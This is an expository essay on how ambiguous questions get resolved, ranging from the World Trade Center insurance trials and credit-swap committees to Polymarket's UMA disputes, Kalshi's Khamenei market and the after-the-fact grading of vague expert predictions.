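The litigation over the World Trade Center's insurance went through most of these steps. In July 2001, the developer Larry Silverstein's company, which had won a 99-year lease on the site, arranged about $3.5 billion of cover "per occurrence" from some two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes destroyed the towers on 11 September, and the loss greatly exceeded that limit. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

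Only one insurer had issued a final policy. The rest had signed binders, temporary contracts that left "occurrence" undefined. During the negotiations, Silverstein's broker had sent many of them its own standard form, which did define the term. The 2003 appeal, *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist), quotes that definition, which treated as one occurrence all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". Another insurer, Travelers, had submitted its own form, which did not define the term.

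The broker had written its definition of "occurrence" to help the policyholder. Deductibles, like limits, applied per occurrence, so a policyholder with two related losses of $10 million and a $1 million deductible would bear $1 million if the losses counted as one occurrence and $2 million if they counted as two. When the loss exceeded the limit, the same definition favoured the insurers, which Judge Walker (2006) called a "perverse effect" in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*.

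In 2003, the appeals court held that under the broker's definition the attacks were plainly one occurrence. It applied this to three insurers, which GlobeSt (2003) put at about 3% of the cover. Without the definition, the court found the word ambiguous under New York law and left it to a jury to work out what the parties had intended. Two juries then divided up the rest:

| Insurers | What settled the matter | Occurrences |
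|---|---|---|
| Three | Appeals court: the broker's definition applied | One |
| Nine, and 20 syndicates at Lloyd's of London | First jury: they had agreed to the broker's form | One |
| Nine others | Second jury: the parties intended a meaning that made it two | Two |

The second verdict, in December 2004, was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich's *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (2005). The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, which entitled Silverstein's company to about $4.6 billion (Claims Journal, 2006), or about 1.3 times the maximum for a single occurrence.

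Nobody in the case disputed what had happened that morning. On Metaculus, an undefined word with plain facts would be a reason to annul. The court could not annul, so it asked juries what each pair of companies had meant by the word in July. The broker had fixed its definition before anyone knew whom it would help, which made it a good resolution rule where it applied but also let it work against the broker.

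### Committees that rule on credit events

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a company or government defaults. Since 2009, regional panels called Determinations Committees, rather than courts or the trading parties, have decided for the whole market whether a "credit event" has triggered payment. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, set up the committees.

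In 2012, each committee had 15 voting members, ten from banks that dealt in the swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling on a credit event needed 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, so the ten dealers could not decide alone and any four members could prevent a decision. A deadlocked question went to three outside experts.

The members had an obvious conflict of interest because their firms traded the contracts they were ruling on, and the rules did not require a firm with money at stake to abstain. Defenders could point to the 80% threshold and the publication of each firm's vote. The members also understood the contracts. But the threshold protects only against a biased minority. If most members would gain from the same answer, a large majority is no evidence that the answer is right.

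The committees' most contested ruling concerned Greece. Early in 2012, the government was about to cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half. The European Central Bank had exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones exempt from the cut, which critics said left other bondholders ranking behind it. On 1 March, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred, and many investors questioned the purpose of swaps that did not cover this. On 9 March, after Greece had used a new law to force the cut on bondholders who refused it, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. An auction valued the bonds at 21.5% of face value, so sellers of protection paid the other 78.5%.

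Both rulings fit the contract's definition, which required a change that bound all holders. The rating agency Standard & Poor's used a different definition and had declared Greece in selective default on 27 February. A forecaster who had given a 95% chance of a Greek default by the end of that month would have had a Brier score of 0.0025 under the agency's definition and 0.9025 under the contract's.

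### Do readers see the ambiguity they want to see?

All these procedures assume that a reader can judge the text without being swayed by the outcome. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a longstanding question about whether judges cite dictionaries and grammar rules to find the ordinary meaning or to justify a result they already prefer.

*Ambiguity About Ambiguity* tested how nearly 1,000 law students judge whether a statute is ambiguous. Students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether the statute was ambiguous in their own minds, according to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*. Those with strong preferences were much less likely to call the text ambiguous. Asking whether ordinary readers would read the text the same way removed that bias. A resolver who cares about the outcome may therefore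 annul few questions and rule confidently on the rest, so a low rate of annulment is not a sign of neutrality.

In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), the same researchers, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, gave more than 1,500 law students short versions of real Supreme Court cases. They asked each student who should win as a matter of policy, then asked the student to set that preference aside and interpret the text. They varied how they asked for the interpretation. In one case, the defendant had sold a pornographic film without knowing that a performer was a minor, and the question was whether the word "knowingly" in the statute covered the performer's age. The table gives the share of students who chose the government's reading in this case.

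| Question | Students who strongly wanted the defendant to win | Students who strongly wanted the government to win |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading better fits the ordinary meaning? | 11% | 85% |
| Which reading would ordinary readers think fits better? | 40% | 37% |

The 74-point gap in the first row almost disappears in the second. This was the strongest result among the four cases that the researchers describe in detail. Across all four, each step on a four-point scale of policy preference moved a student's own reading by 0.53 points on a similar scale. Asking what the drafters had intended reduced this effect only to 0.48, while asking about ordinary readers reduced it to 0.21.

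Suppose 5% of a forecaster's questions are as unclear as the film case, and the forecaster gave 90% to one of the two readings each time. Two resolvers with strong, opposite preferences would produce mean Brier scores about 0.030 apart if each chose the reading they thought better. That difference is larger than the one Kučinskas and colleagues found between superforecasters and the best AI systems of the time. If both resolvers instead asked how ordinary readers would take the words, their scores would differ by about 0.001.

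The students' preferences also affected their predictions of how a court would rule, though less than they affected the students' own readings. In the two cases with reported figures, each step of preference moved the prediction by 0.16 points in one and 0.18 in the other. Forecasters who try to anticipate a resolver probably also overestimate the chance of the ruling they would like.

Most of the participants were in their first semester of law school, and nobody has shown that experienced judges do as badly. Farnsworth and colleagues doubt that training helps much, since an earlier round found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year. They also note that, from 1953 to 2004, how often a US Supreme Court justice sided with the government in divided criminal cases about the Constitution had a correlation of 0.94 with how often the justice did so in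 divided cases about ordinary statutes, although the texts were quite different. They accept that bias is not the whole explanation. A more basic limit is that the experiment shows the ordinary-reader question gives answers that depend less on preference, but not that those answers are correct.

### Asking ordinary readers directly

*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts survey ordinary readers instead of imagining how they would read a disputed clause. A court would ask a large representative sample what the clause means and adopt the majority's reading. Courts already accept surveys in trademark cases. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz tried the method on five real disputes, and *How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) summarises some of the results.

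In a survey of 1,000 people about the Vargas crash, 51% thought the insurance policy probably or definitely did not cover it and 26% thought it did, so the most popular reading was the one the appeals court had rejected. The court had asked whether the insurer's reading was the only fair one, and the opposing reading, shared by a quarter of respondents, may well be fair too. A survey instead identifies the reading that would surprise the fewest people, which is closer to what a forecasting platform needs if it wants forecasters to answer the same question. Metaculus has a similar standard for a good question: a community reading its terms should be able to agree on whether an outcome satisfies them.

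The second case involved a woman whose neighbours paid her to look after their son. The boy was hurt while she was making a meal for him and her own child. Her home insurance excluded injuries "arising out of business pursuits", except for activities "ordinarily incident to nonbusiness pursuits". Among survey respondents, 47% thought the policy did not cover the injury and 34% thought it did. A second group read a shorter clause that excluded injuries arising out of the homeowner's business pursuits. In that group, 58% thought the policy did not cover the injury and 28% thought it did.

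Ben-Shahar and colleagues conclude that the insurer might have won if it had tested its wording first. But the shorter clause also covers less, because it leaves out the exception on which the woman's claim depended. The advice to test wording before anyone relies on it still applies to forecasting. A platform could show a draft question to a few dozen people with several invented outcomes, ask how each should resolve, and rewrite the question if they split. Since this happens before the real outcome exists, it can't favour anybody's forecast.

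The third result concerns consistency. The same judge found that Yahoo's privacy policy disclosed that the company scanned users' emails to target advertising, and that Gmail's did not. In a survey that gave people text adapted from one policy or the other, large majorities of both groups thought the policy disclosed the practice, with no significant difference between the groups.

In a review of the proposal on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, the law professor David Hoffman objected that survey respondents have a reason to read the clause but real customers usually don't, so the survey finds a meaning nobody had in mind at the time. This objection is weaker for forecasting questions, because forecasters want a good score and so have a reason to read the question closely. Hoffman also noted that the proposal leaves some choices open, such as how much context to give respondents and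 how large a majority to require. Whoever makes those choices after the event has some of the discretion the survey was meant to remove.

### Language models as readers of legal terms

Some judges now ask language models for the ordinary meaning of a word, which is much cheaper than a survey. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that when a term has several legitimate readings, a model may return only one without indicating that others exist. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts", instead of reviewing each book by hand. Some models also embed incompatible definitions of hate speech, so the answer can depend on which model is used.

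People and institutions also settle on single meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different because one system handles so many questions, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no reasoning to trace or body to appeal to. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful. The automatic resolver that Bosse and colleagues used may be an example of a model settling on one reading, since it annulled far fewer questions than their hand check suggested it should.

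Rewording the instructions can expose the hidden choice. Asking the law students how ordinary readers would read the text, rather than how they read it themselves, cut support for the government from 85% to 37% in one group. A record keeper can give a model each forecasting question under two wordings of the instructions and count how often the ruling changes. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and the two rulings differ, one of them is wrong, so a difference on 8% of such questions means the two wordings have an average error rate of at least 4%. Agreement is weaker evidence because the model can make the same mistake under both wordings.

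## Disputed outcomes on prediction markets

A prediction market has to rule on unclear questions within days because it holds traders' money until then. Polymarket pays outsiders to propose outcomes and lets holders of a crypto token settle disputes, while Kalshi makes its own rulings.

### From proposal to payout on Polymarket

Every Polymarket market has written rules that specify a source, an end date and the treatment of edge cases, and the rules override the title. Rulings go through UMA, a blockchain service that supplies contracts with facts about the outside world. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the steps:

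1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute sets the proposal aside and opens a new round, with another proposal and another two-hour window.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA's token holders debate the question for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord and then vote for about 48 hours.

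Voters can choose Yes, No, "too early" or "unknown". If they choose "unknown", every share pays 50 cents, whichever side it was on.

The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond, and the winner receives half of it. Someone with no money in the market therefore stands to gain $375 or lose $750, and should object only if the chance $w$ of winning satisfies

$$375\,w > 750\,(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

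A trader with $10,000 at stake would dispute a result even with a much lower chance of winning the dispute. Wrong proposals are therefore likely to be challenged in large markets but may not be in small ones. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes these steps to explain how a baseball market, Astros vs. Dodgers, got the wrong result, and notes that the system depends on someone being available to dispute a bad proposal. According to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, nobody can challenge an accepted outcome after the dispute window closes. Undisputed errors therefore enter the record but don't appear in counts of disputes.

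### How often anyone objects

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the best count, based on Polymarket resolutions reconstructed from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. Of 159,447 proposals, 1,604 (1.0%) were disputed. In the argument over the Venezuelan election market, one commenter had guessed that 5% of markets end in dispute, and another had guessed 0.3% to 1%.

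The rate varied almost tenfold between versions of the contract that Polymarket used to send questions to UMA:

| Contract version | Proposals | Disputed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,006 | 22 | 0.7% |
| Version 2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| Version 3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| Version 4 (from August 2025) | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |
| Contract for events with several rival outcomes | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |

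Version 4 works with a newer UMA contract that can restrict proposals to an approved list, although Polymarket still says anyone can propose. Experienced proposers may make fewer mistakes, but the mix of questions also changed over time, and Nechepurenko draws no conclusion about the cause.

Token holders vote on a market's outcome only when someone disputes a second or later proposal. This happened in 253 of the disputes, or about one for every 630 proposals.

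*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,323 votes in UMA's own records up to the end of May 2026, 13 times as many. Part of the difference comes from the extra six months on a fast-growing site, and UMA also has customers other than Polymarket. UMA's token holders also seem to vote on first disputes, to decide who loses the bond, while the market moves on to a new proposal. By Nechepurenko's cutoff, 1,403 disputes had sent a question back for a new round, yet all but 314 proposals had a final settlement at UMA, so most of the abandoned proposals must have received a ruling too. A "dispute rate" can thus mean the share of proposals that anyone challenged, the share of markets that voters decided, or the number of votes UMA held.

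Most disputes are about timing, not ambiguity. In the records that Liu, Yang and colleagues collected, 54% of votes ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". A "too early" ruling usually means that someone proposed an answer before the rules allowed it, and the same answer may be correct a week later. Nechepurenko's figures also suggest that disputers are usually right to object. On version 4, the final value differed from the proposed one for 86 proposals. An unchallenged proposal becomes final automatically, so all 86 must have been among the 144 disputed proposals, which means about 60% of disputes succeeded.

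The study also found that 99.9% of the version 4 proposals settled in November 2025 matched the final value, but for the same reason, that figure mostly reflects how rarely anyone objected.

Polymarket can also clarify a question after trading has begun, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko found that market creators had issued 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 questions, 0.7% of the total. Newer contracts create the request to UMA when the market opens, and 83% of clarifications came after that request and before the first proposal. (The percentage counts a clarification more than once if it applied to several requests on the same question.) Trading was therefore usually still under way when a question's meaning changed or became more definite. A study that samples prices a month before resolution may score some of them against rules that traders had not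 yet seen.

Another 9% of clarifications came after a question had gone back for a new round, usually because of a dispute. Polymarket tells voters to consider its clarifications, so one issued at that stage can decide the market, which makes the token vote less independent of the company than it appears.

### Why voters follow the expected majority

UMA weights votes by the number of tokens a voter has staked. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), reports that the five largest wallets control 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest control more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. The true concentration could be higher, because one person can own several wallets.

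UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and takes tokens from those who don't. Suppose a voter thinks Yes is the right reading but sees a 60% chance that No will win. If the reward and the penalty are about the same size, voting No is more profitable, however sure the voter is about Yes. If enough voters reason this way, an outcome can win because voters expected it to, even if few of them thought it was right. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces they thought other readers would pick.

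When the answer is obvious, everyone expects everyone else to vote for it, and the incentive to vote with the majority produces the right result. When a question has two defensible answers, voters must look for other clues about how the majority will vote. UMA keeps ballots secret until the voting closes, but the debate is public, large holders can make their views known, and voters can see the market price. If traders set that price by guessing how voters will vote, and voters then follow it, neither group adds much information about the event.

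Some voters may also have bets on the result. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe how such a voter could profit. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing side cost almost nothing, and someone who buys them and then swings the vote collects a dollar on each. The prospect of UMA's token losing value after a scandal would be some deterrent, but the size of that loss is unrelated to the gain from any particular market. The researchers propose a second panel that can review a vote and confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a wrong outcome. They accept that this works only where a correct answer exists. If a question has two reasonable readings, there is no basis for punishing either group of voters.

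### A suit, a mineral deal and a bitcoin sale

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. The rules required a photograph or video of him in one and relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. After disputes, the market resolved No. Traders who had bet on Yes objected that the pictures and press coverage clearly supported them, and some accused large token holders of voting in favor of their own bets.

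The outfit probably qualified if a suit is a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth, but it may not have if a suit is whatever people picture when they hear the word. The clause about reporting also left unclear how much disagreement among journalists would prevent a consensus. Surveying ordinary readers about what they would call the outfit, as Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz propose for contracts, could have settled the meaning of "suit" but not that of "consensus".

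The March 2025 dispute over a market on Ukraine's minerals was about the facts. Traders had exchanged about $7 million on whether the Ukrainian government would accept a mineral agreement with the United States before April. Somebody proposed settling the market as Yes, others disputed the proposal, and the token holders confirmed Yes. Liu, Yang and colleagues use this as their main example of a failed settlement, because public evidence showed that the two governments had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. The governments signed one on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

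Polymarket described the vote as an unprecedented attack by a large UMA holder but did not refund the losing side. Reports at the time attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder. If that is right, other voters must have supplied at least another 40 points to reach the 65% threshold. Some may have believed that Ukraine had already agreed in principle. Others may have expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of the second explanation, in which voters are afraid to choose the truth after a large holder has visibly backed another outcome.

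In May 2026, Strategy, a company with very large bitcoin holdings, sold some of its bitcoin before a Polymarket deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. The market resolved No, and traders sued Polymarket in July. Supporters of No could argue that nobody outside the company could have confirmed a sale at the deadline, while supporters of Yes could reply that the sale still happened in time.

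The two readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will sell before the deadline and a 50% chance that, if it does, it will also disclose the sale by then. The right price is 30 cents if the sale date counts and 15 cents if the disclosure date counts. Question writers can prevent this problem by stating which date counts and setting a later deadline for evidence.

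### How Kalshi decides

Kalshi determines outcomes itself. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract's terms specify the rules and the source, and the exchange applies them when the source publishes its data, usually within about one to twelve hours of the market closing. Kalshi's (2025) rulebook also provides for an Outcome Review Committee, a disciplinary panel, and an appeals committee.

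Contract terms can be very detailed. A Kalshi contract on whether a golfer will make the cut, meaning qualify for a tournament's later rounds, specifies that only the first cut counts if there is a secondary one. If the golfer withdraws before teeing off, the market resolves to the "last fair price", which Kalshi determines at its sole discretion.

This system can correct a bad proposal without a vote, and no outsider can buy influence over the ruling. But Kalshi writes the terms, interprets them and can amend them. In October 2025, it filed an emergency amendment to election contracts that it had already certified with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) (*CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts*, 2025). Its sister company, Kalshi Trading, also trades on the exchange as a market maker. That resembles the conflict of interest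 on the committees that rule on credit default swaps, although those committees publish each firm's vote.

### The Khamenei market

Kalshi's best-documented dispute concerns the market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", which opened in January 2026. On 28 February, US and Israeli strikes on Iran killed Khamenei. Kalshi settled the market at the last traded price before his death, rather than paying $1 per contract to people who had bet that he would be out before 1 March. Five days later, two traders filed a class action in federal court in California. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* reported the suit, citing Reuters.

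According to the plaintiffs' complaint in *Risch v Kalshi* (2026), the summary on the market's page stated that the market would resolve to Yes if Khamenei "leaves office before March 1, 2026". Kalshi relied on a separate provision that bases the payout on the last price before death if a leader leaves "solely because they have died". The plaintiffs argue that the summary omitted this exception, and that Kalshi later admitted its earlier disclosures had been "grammatically ambiguous". They add that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, particularly with an American fleet nearby.

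On 28 February, one plaintiff, Yonatan Gliksman, spent about $100 on 1,451 contracts, which would have paid $1,451 if the market had resolved Yes. Gliksman's last purchase was at 2:51 p.m., eight minutes before Kalshi paused trading, when reports of the strikes and of Khamenei's death had been circulating for hours. Kalshi could reply that the exception was in the contract's terms, and that exchanges have good reasons not to let people profit from a killing. A court that reads unclear wording against the drafter would favour the traders, since Kalshi wrote both the summary and the exception. Another suit, the *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), seeks to represent buyers of both Yes and No contracts.

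The exception completely changes what the price means. Let $a$ be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline and $d$ the chance that the leader dies in office before then. If a death settles the market at its last price $p$, the fair price satisfies

$$p = a + d\,p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{a}{1-d}$$

Settling at the last price removes any gain or loss from the death itself, so the right price is the same as the forecast for a question that would be annulled on a death. With a 3% chance of leaving alive and a 20% chance of dying, the price should be 3.75 cents. Someone who had read only the summary would pay up to 23 cents. On the day of the strikes, the page showed about 6% to 7%. A reader could easily have taken that as the chance that Khamenei would be gone by March, but for traders who knew about the exception it was close to the chance that he would leave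 alive.

The ruling also has a large effect on scores. Suppose the market settled at 6 cents and an outside forecaster had said 90%. If forecasts are scored on the event having happened, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the market gets 0.88. If they are scored against the settlement value, the forecaster gets 0.71 and the market gets a perfect 0.

Two days after the strikes, Kalshi filed a rule that makes this treatment the default for any contract about a person who dies before the contract expires, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The rule took effect on 17 March, according to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*. If the events leading to the death have already affected trading, Kalshi can use the last price from before those events became public. If no traded price is fair, the Outcome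 Review Committee sets one. Traders now have notice of the exception, but Kalshi still has to judge when an event became public and which price was fair.

### What US regulators require

American law leaves most of the wording of settlement terms to the exchanges, including how to define a word like "suit". The Commodity Exchange Act requires them to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and the CFTC's guidance calls for settlement values that are reliable, public and timely. An exchange can usually certify for itself that a new contract or rule complies.

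Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) summarises several documents on event contracts that the CFTC issued in early 2026. On 25 February, its enforcement division warned that the usual bans on abusive trading apply to these contracts. On 12 March, the commission issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for public comment before an agency drafts a rule. The notice isn't binding, so it added no new requirement for settlement terms. Staff guidance issued the same day dealt particularly with sports contracts.

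The regulator has been firmer about changes to completed trades. On 12 July 2026, Kalshi filed an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain contracts traders had already bought. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed the exchange to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. The order protects traders from having their positions cancelled, which is a separate issue from how an exchange interprets an unclear term.

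### Scoring a market against its own rulings

Studies of a market's accuracy normally treat its recorded outcomes as the truth. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Polymarket's resolutions to score AI forecasts. When a study scores the market's own forecasts, the same institution supplies both the forecasts and the answers, and prices start to reflect the expected ruling before it is issued.

Take a market like the one on the mineral deal, where the ruling was Yes and the facts supported No. The prices here are invented:

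| When | Price of Yes | Brier score against the ruling | Brier score against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| During the dispute | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| As the vote closes | 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 |

When a market is resolved by a wrong ruling, early prices that were right about the event are scored as bad misses, while late prices score very well because traders had worked out how the vote would go. Accuracy figures taken shortly before resolution are therefore the most likely to hide a wrong ruling.

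The effect on Polymarket's overall record is probably small. Disputes over a second or later proposal amounted to 0.16% of proposals. If voters had decided all of those markets wrongly, and the price had put 95% on the wrong outcome each time, correcting the outcomes would raise the average Brier score by only 0.0016 × 0.90, or about 0.0014. In a set of 200 prominent political markets with ten contested rulings, the same assumptions would give an increase of 0.045, more than twice the gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best AI systems in the comparison by Kučinskas and colleagues. Even if Polymarket is well calibrated overall, it may therefore not be well calibrated on its most controversial markets.

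Ambiguity also barely affects the typical price. About 0.16% of markets go to a vote, so even if those votes were coin tosses, a contract on an event with a 1% chance would be priced at 1.08 cents instead of 1 cent.

Errors that nobody disputed are harder to count. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, provide a partial check. They used an AI system with web search to find the first report of 208 geopolitical events, such as military strikes, and worked out from the dates how each related market should have resolved. Their answers matched Polymarket's rulings in 98% of the markets. The remaining 2% is not a reliable error rate for the whole site, because Fan and colleagues had already removed many of the doubtful cases. They kept only events that a single news report could settle, and dropped those where the dates they found conflicted with the market. Some of the mismatches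 could also be their own mistakes. If Polymarket did resolve 2% of markets wrongly, and prices in all of those had been at 95% on the wrong side, the average Brier score would be too low by 0.018.

Outcome errors can also come in groups. Polymarket listed one question, whether the United States would strike Iran, with 63 different deadlines. A week before the attack on 28 February, 25 of those markets were still trading, and the attack caused 18 of them to resolve Yes. If there had been a dispute over whether the attack counted as a strike, one ruling would have determined all 18 outcomes. An analyst who treated those outcomes as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

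Reported accuracy also depends on how it is measured. In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were right 90.4% of the time one month before resolution, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. But always predicting No would be right on 74% of its Yes-or-No markets. Fan and colleagues instead looked at events that happened. One day before the first report, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of the geopolitical events and for all 51 of the central bank decisions used for comparison.

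Calibration studies need a rule for markets that pay out 50-50. The price of a Yes share should equal its expected payout, so with a 60% chance of Yes, a 30% chance of No and a 10% chance of a split, it should be 65 cents. Across 100 such markets, an analyst who drops the splits will typically find that Yes came true in 60 of the remaining 90, or 66.7%, and will think the price was slightly too low. Recording each split as one half gives an average outcome of 65%, which matches the price. Nechepurenko defines price error as the distance between the price and a payout of 0, one half or 1, and warns that a gap may reflect unclear rules, fees or delay as well as a bad forecast.

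Data collection can also exclude markets. When Nechepurenko matched blockchain records to Polymarket's published descriptions by their exact identifiers, 56% of questions had a match. The rate was above 95% for versions 2 to 4 of the contract, but none of the 76,271 questions from the contract for events with several rival outcomes matched. They made up 41% of all questions and 39% of disputes. A calibration study that used the same matching method would unintentionally leave out these questions, including the disputed ones.

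## Grading vague predictions after the fact

Traders in a disputed market can argue about its written rules, but most public predictions, such as those by columnists, consultancies and intelligence agencies, have no such rules. Years later, a *grader*, someone who judges after the fact whether a loosely worded prediction came true, has to decide on the rules as well as the verdict, usually already knowing what happened.

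### One sentence, six verdicts

In its 2006 forecast for Iran, the private intelligence company Stratfor wrote that the crisis over the country's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down." Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) cite this sentence in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* to show how hard such forecasts are to score. People read "likely" as anything from 30% to 80%, and a negotiated settlement could count as a retreat by Iran, a retreat by its opponents, or a success for everybody.

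Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but kept the right to enrich. The table shows the sentence's score under six grading methods.

| Grader's choice | Outcome | Brier score if "likely" means 80% | If it means 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast covers 2006 only | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
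| It runs to the end of 2015, and accepting limits counts | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| It runs to the end of 2015, and only giving up enrichment counts | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| The 2015 agreement was half a retreat | One half | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| There are two predictions: a settlement, and a one-sided retreat by Iran | Yes and No | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| The sentence is too vague to grade | None | None | None |

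A reasonable grader could make any of these choices. "Eventually" suggests a long deadline, but the sentence appeared in an annual forecast. The choices also interact, because reading "likely" as a high probability helps the company if the outcome is graded Yes and hurts it if the outcome is graded No.

Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can matter just as much. In 2007, a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the country's intelligence agencies, judged that outside countries were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq or of its prospects for stability. Lehner and colleagues counted this as two forecasts, and readers took each to mean a probability of about 83%. The person who checked the outcomes judged the forecast about violence wrong and the one about stability right. The sentence was therefore half right when counted as two predictions, but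 it would have been wrong if counted as a single claim that outside countries would be a major driver of neither.

### Experts who were almost right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of expert predictions, covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The questions were much clearer than Stratfor's sentence. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that experts typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Even so, many experts whose forecasts had failed denied that they had been wrong.

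LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that experts use when their predictions fail. In two of them, the expert claims that the event almost happened or that it will happen later, and a grader who agreed would record something other than a miss. Accepting a third, that the test was logically flawed, would remove the question from the record. A fourth is that the expert made the right mistake, as when someone overestimates a danger because underestimating it would have been worse, and accepting it would require a different scoring rule. In the other three, the expert accepts the outcome but disputes what it shows about them, blaming an unlikely outside shock, bad luck or a hopelessly unpredictable world.

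Some of these defences must sometimes be true. If a coup fails because one officer overslept, a forecaster who gave it 70% may have understood the country better than one who gave it 5%. But experts often claimed that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, while, as Collins notes, almost none of them argued that their rivals' failed predictions should be excused for the same reason.

Tetlock took the objections seriously enough to rescore the forecasts. They mattered most for the book's main comparison, between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. LeCompte describes how each adjustment affected the gap:

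| Objection | Adjustment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Our errors were on the safe side | Correct for overestimating change for the better or worse | No logical correction removed it |
| We make bolder forecasts | Extra credit for being right at 0% or 100% | No reasonable amount made up for the misses |
| Our questions were harder | Adjust for difficulty | Both groups improved, and the gap remained |
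| The recorded outcome is wrong | Allow for disputed outcomes | Both groups disputed about as often, so hedgehogs did not catch up |
| It nearly happened | Partial credit for near misses | Narrowed, but closed only with implausibly large credit |

Near-miss credit helped hedgehogs the most because they had more misses to excuse. For example, suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance, and a fox a 70% chance, to events that happen 60% of the time. Their mean Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.25, where lower is better. If a grader records every miss as half true, both score 0.07. With any smaller credit, the fox still scores better.

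That calculation treats both forecasters alike. If the grader gives the half credit only to the hedgehog, because only the hedgehog asks for it, excusing 31% of the hedgehog's misses is enough for a tie at 0.25. Graders who hear appeals should therefore apply each concession to every forecast it could affect, including those of forecasters who didn't appeal.

The defences also affected how experts learned. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs after each outcome with the change that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, required given their earlier statements. Hedgehogs made 19% of the required change after a failed forecast and 80% after a successful one. For foxes, the figures were 59% and 60%.

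### Hindsight bias and blind grading

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to believe that they expected it or that it was easy to foresee. Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Tetlock recalls in Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting* that nobody predicted the direction Mikhail Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, but afterwards virtually everybody had a compelling explanation for it.

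A written forecast of 40% still means 40% after the outcome is known, but people can reinterpret a verbal forecast. Lehner and colleagues expected forecasters to remember a "fair chance" as having meant a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. Suppose a grader makes the same mistake and reads the phrase as 60% after a Yes and 40% after a No. Every such forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, so a forecaster who wrote "fair chance" for every question would appear to have skill.

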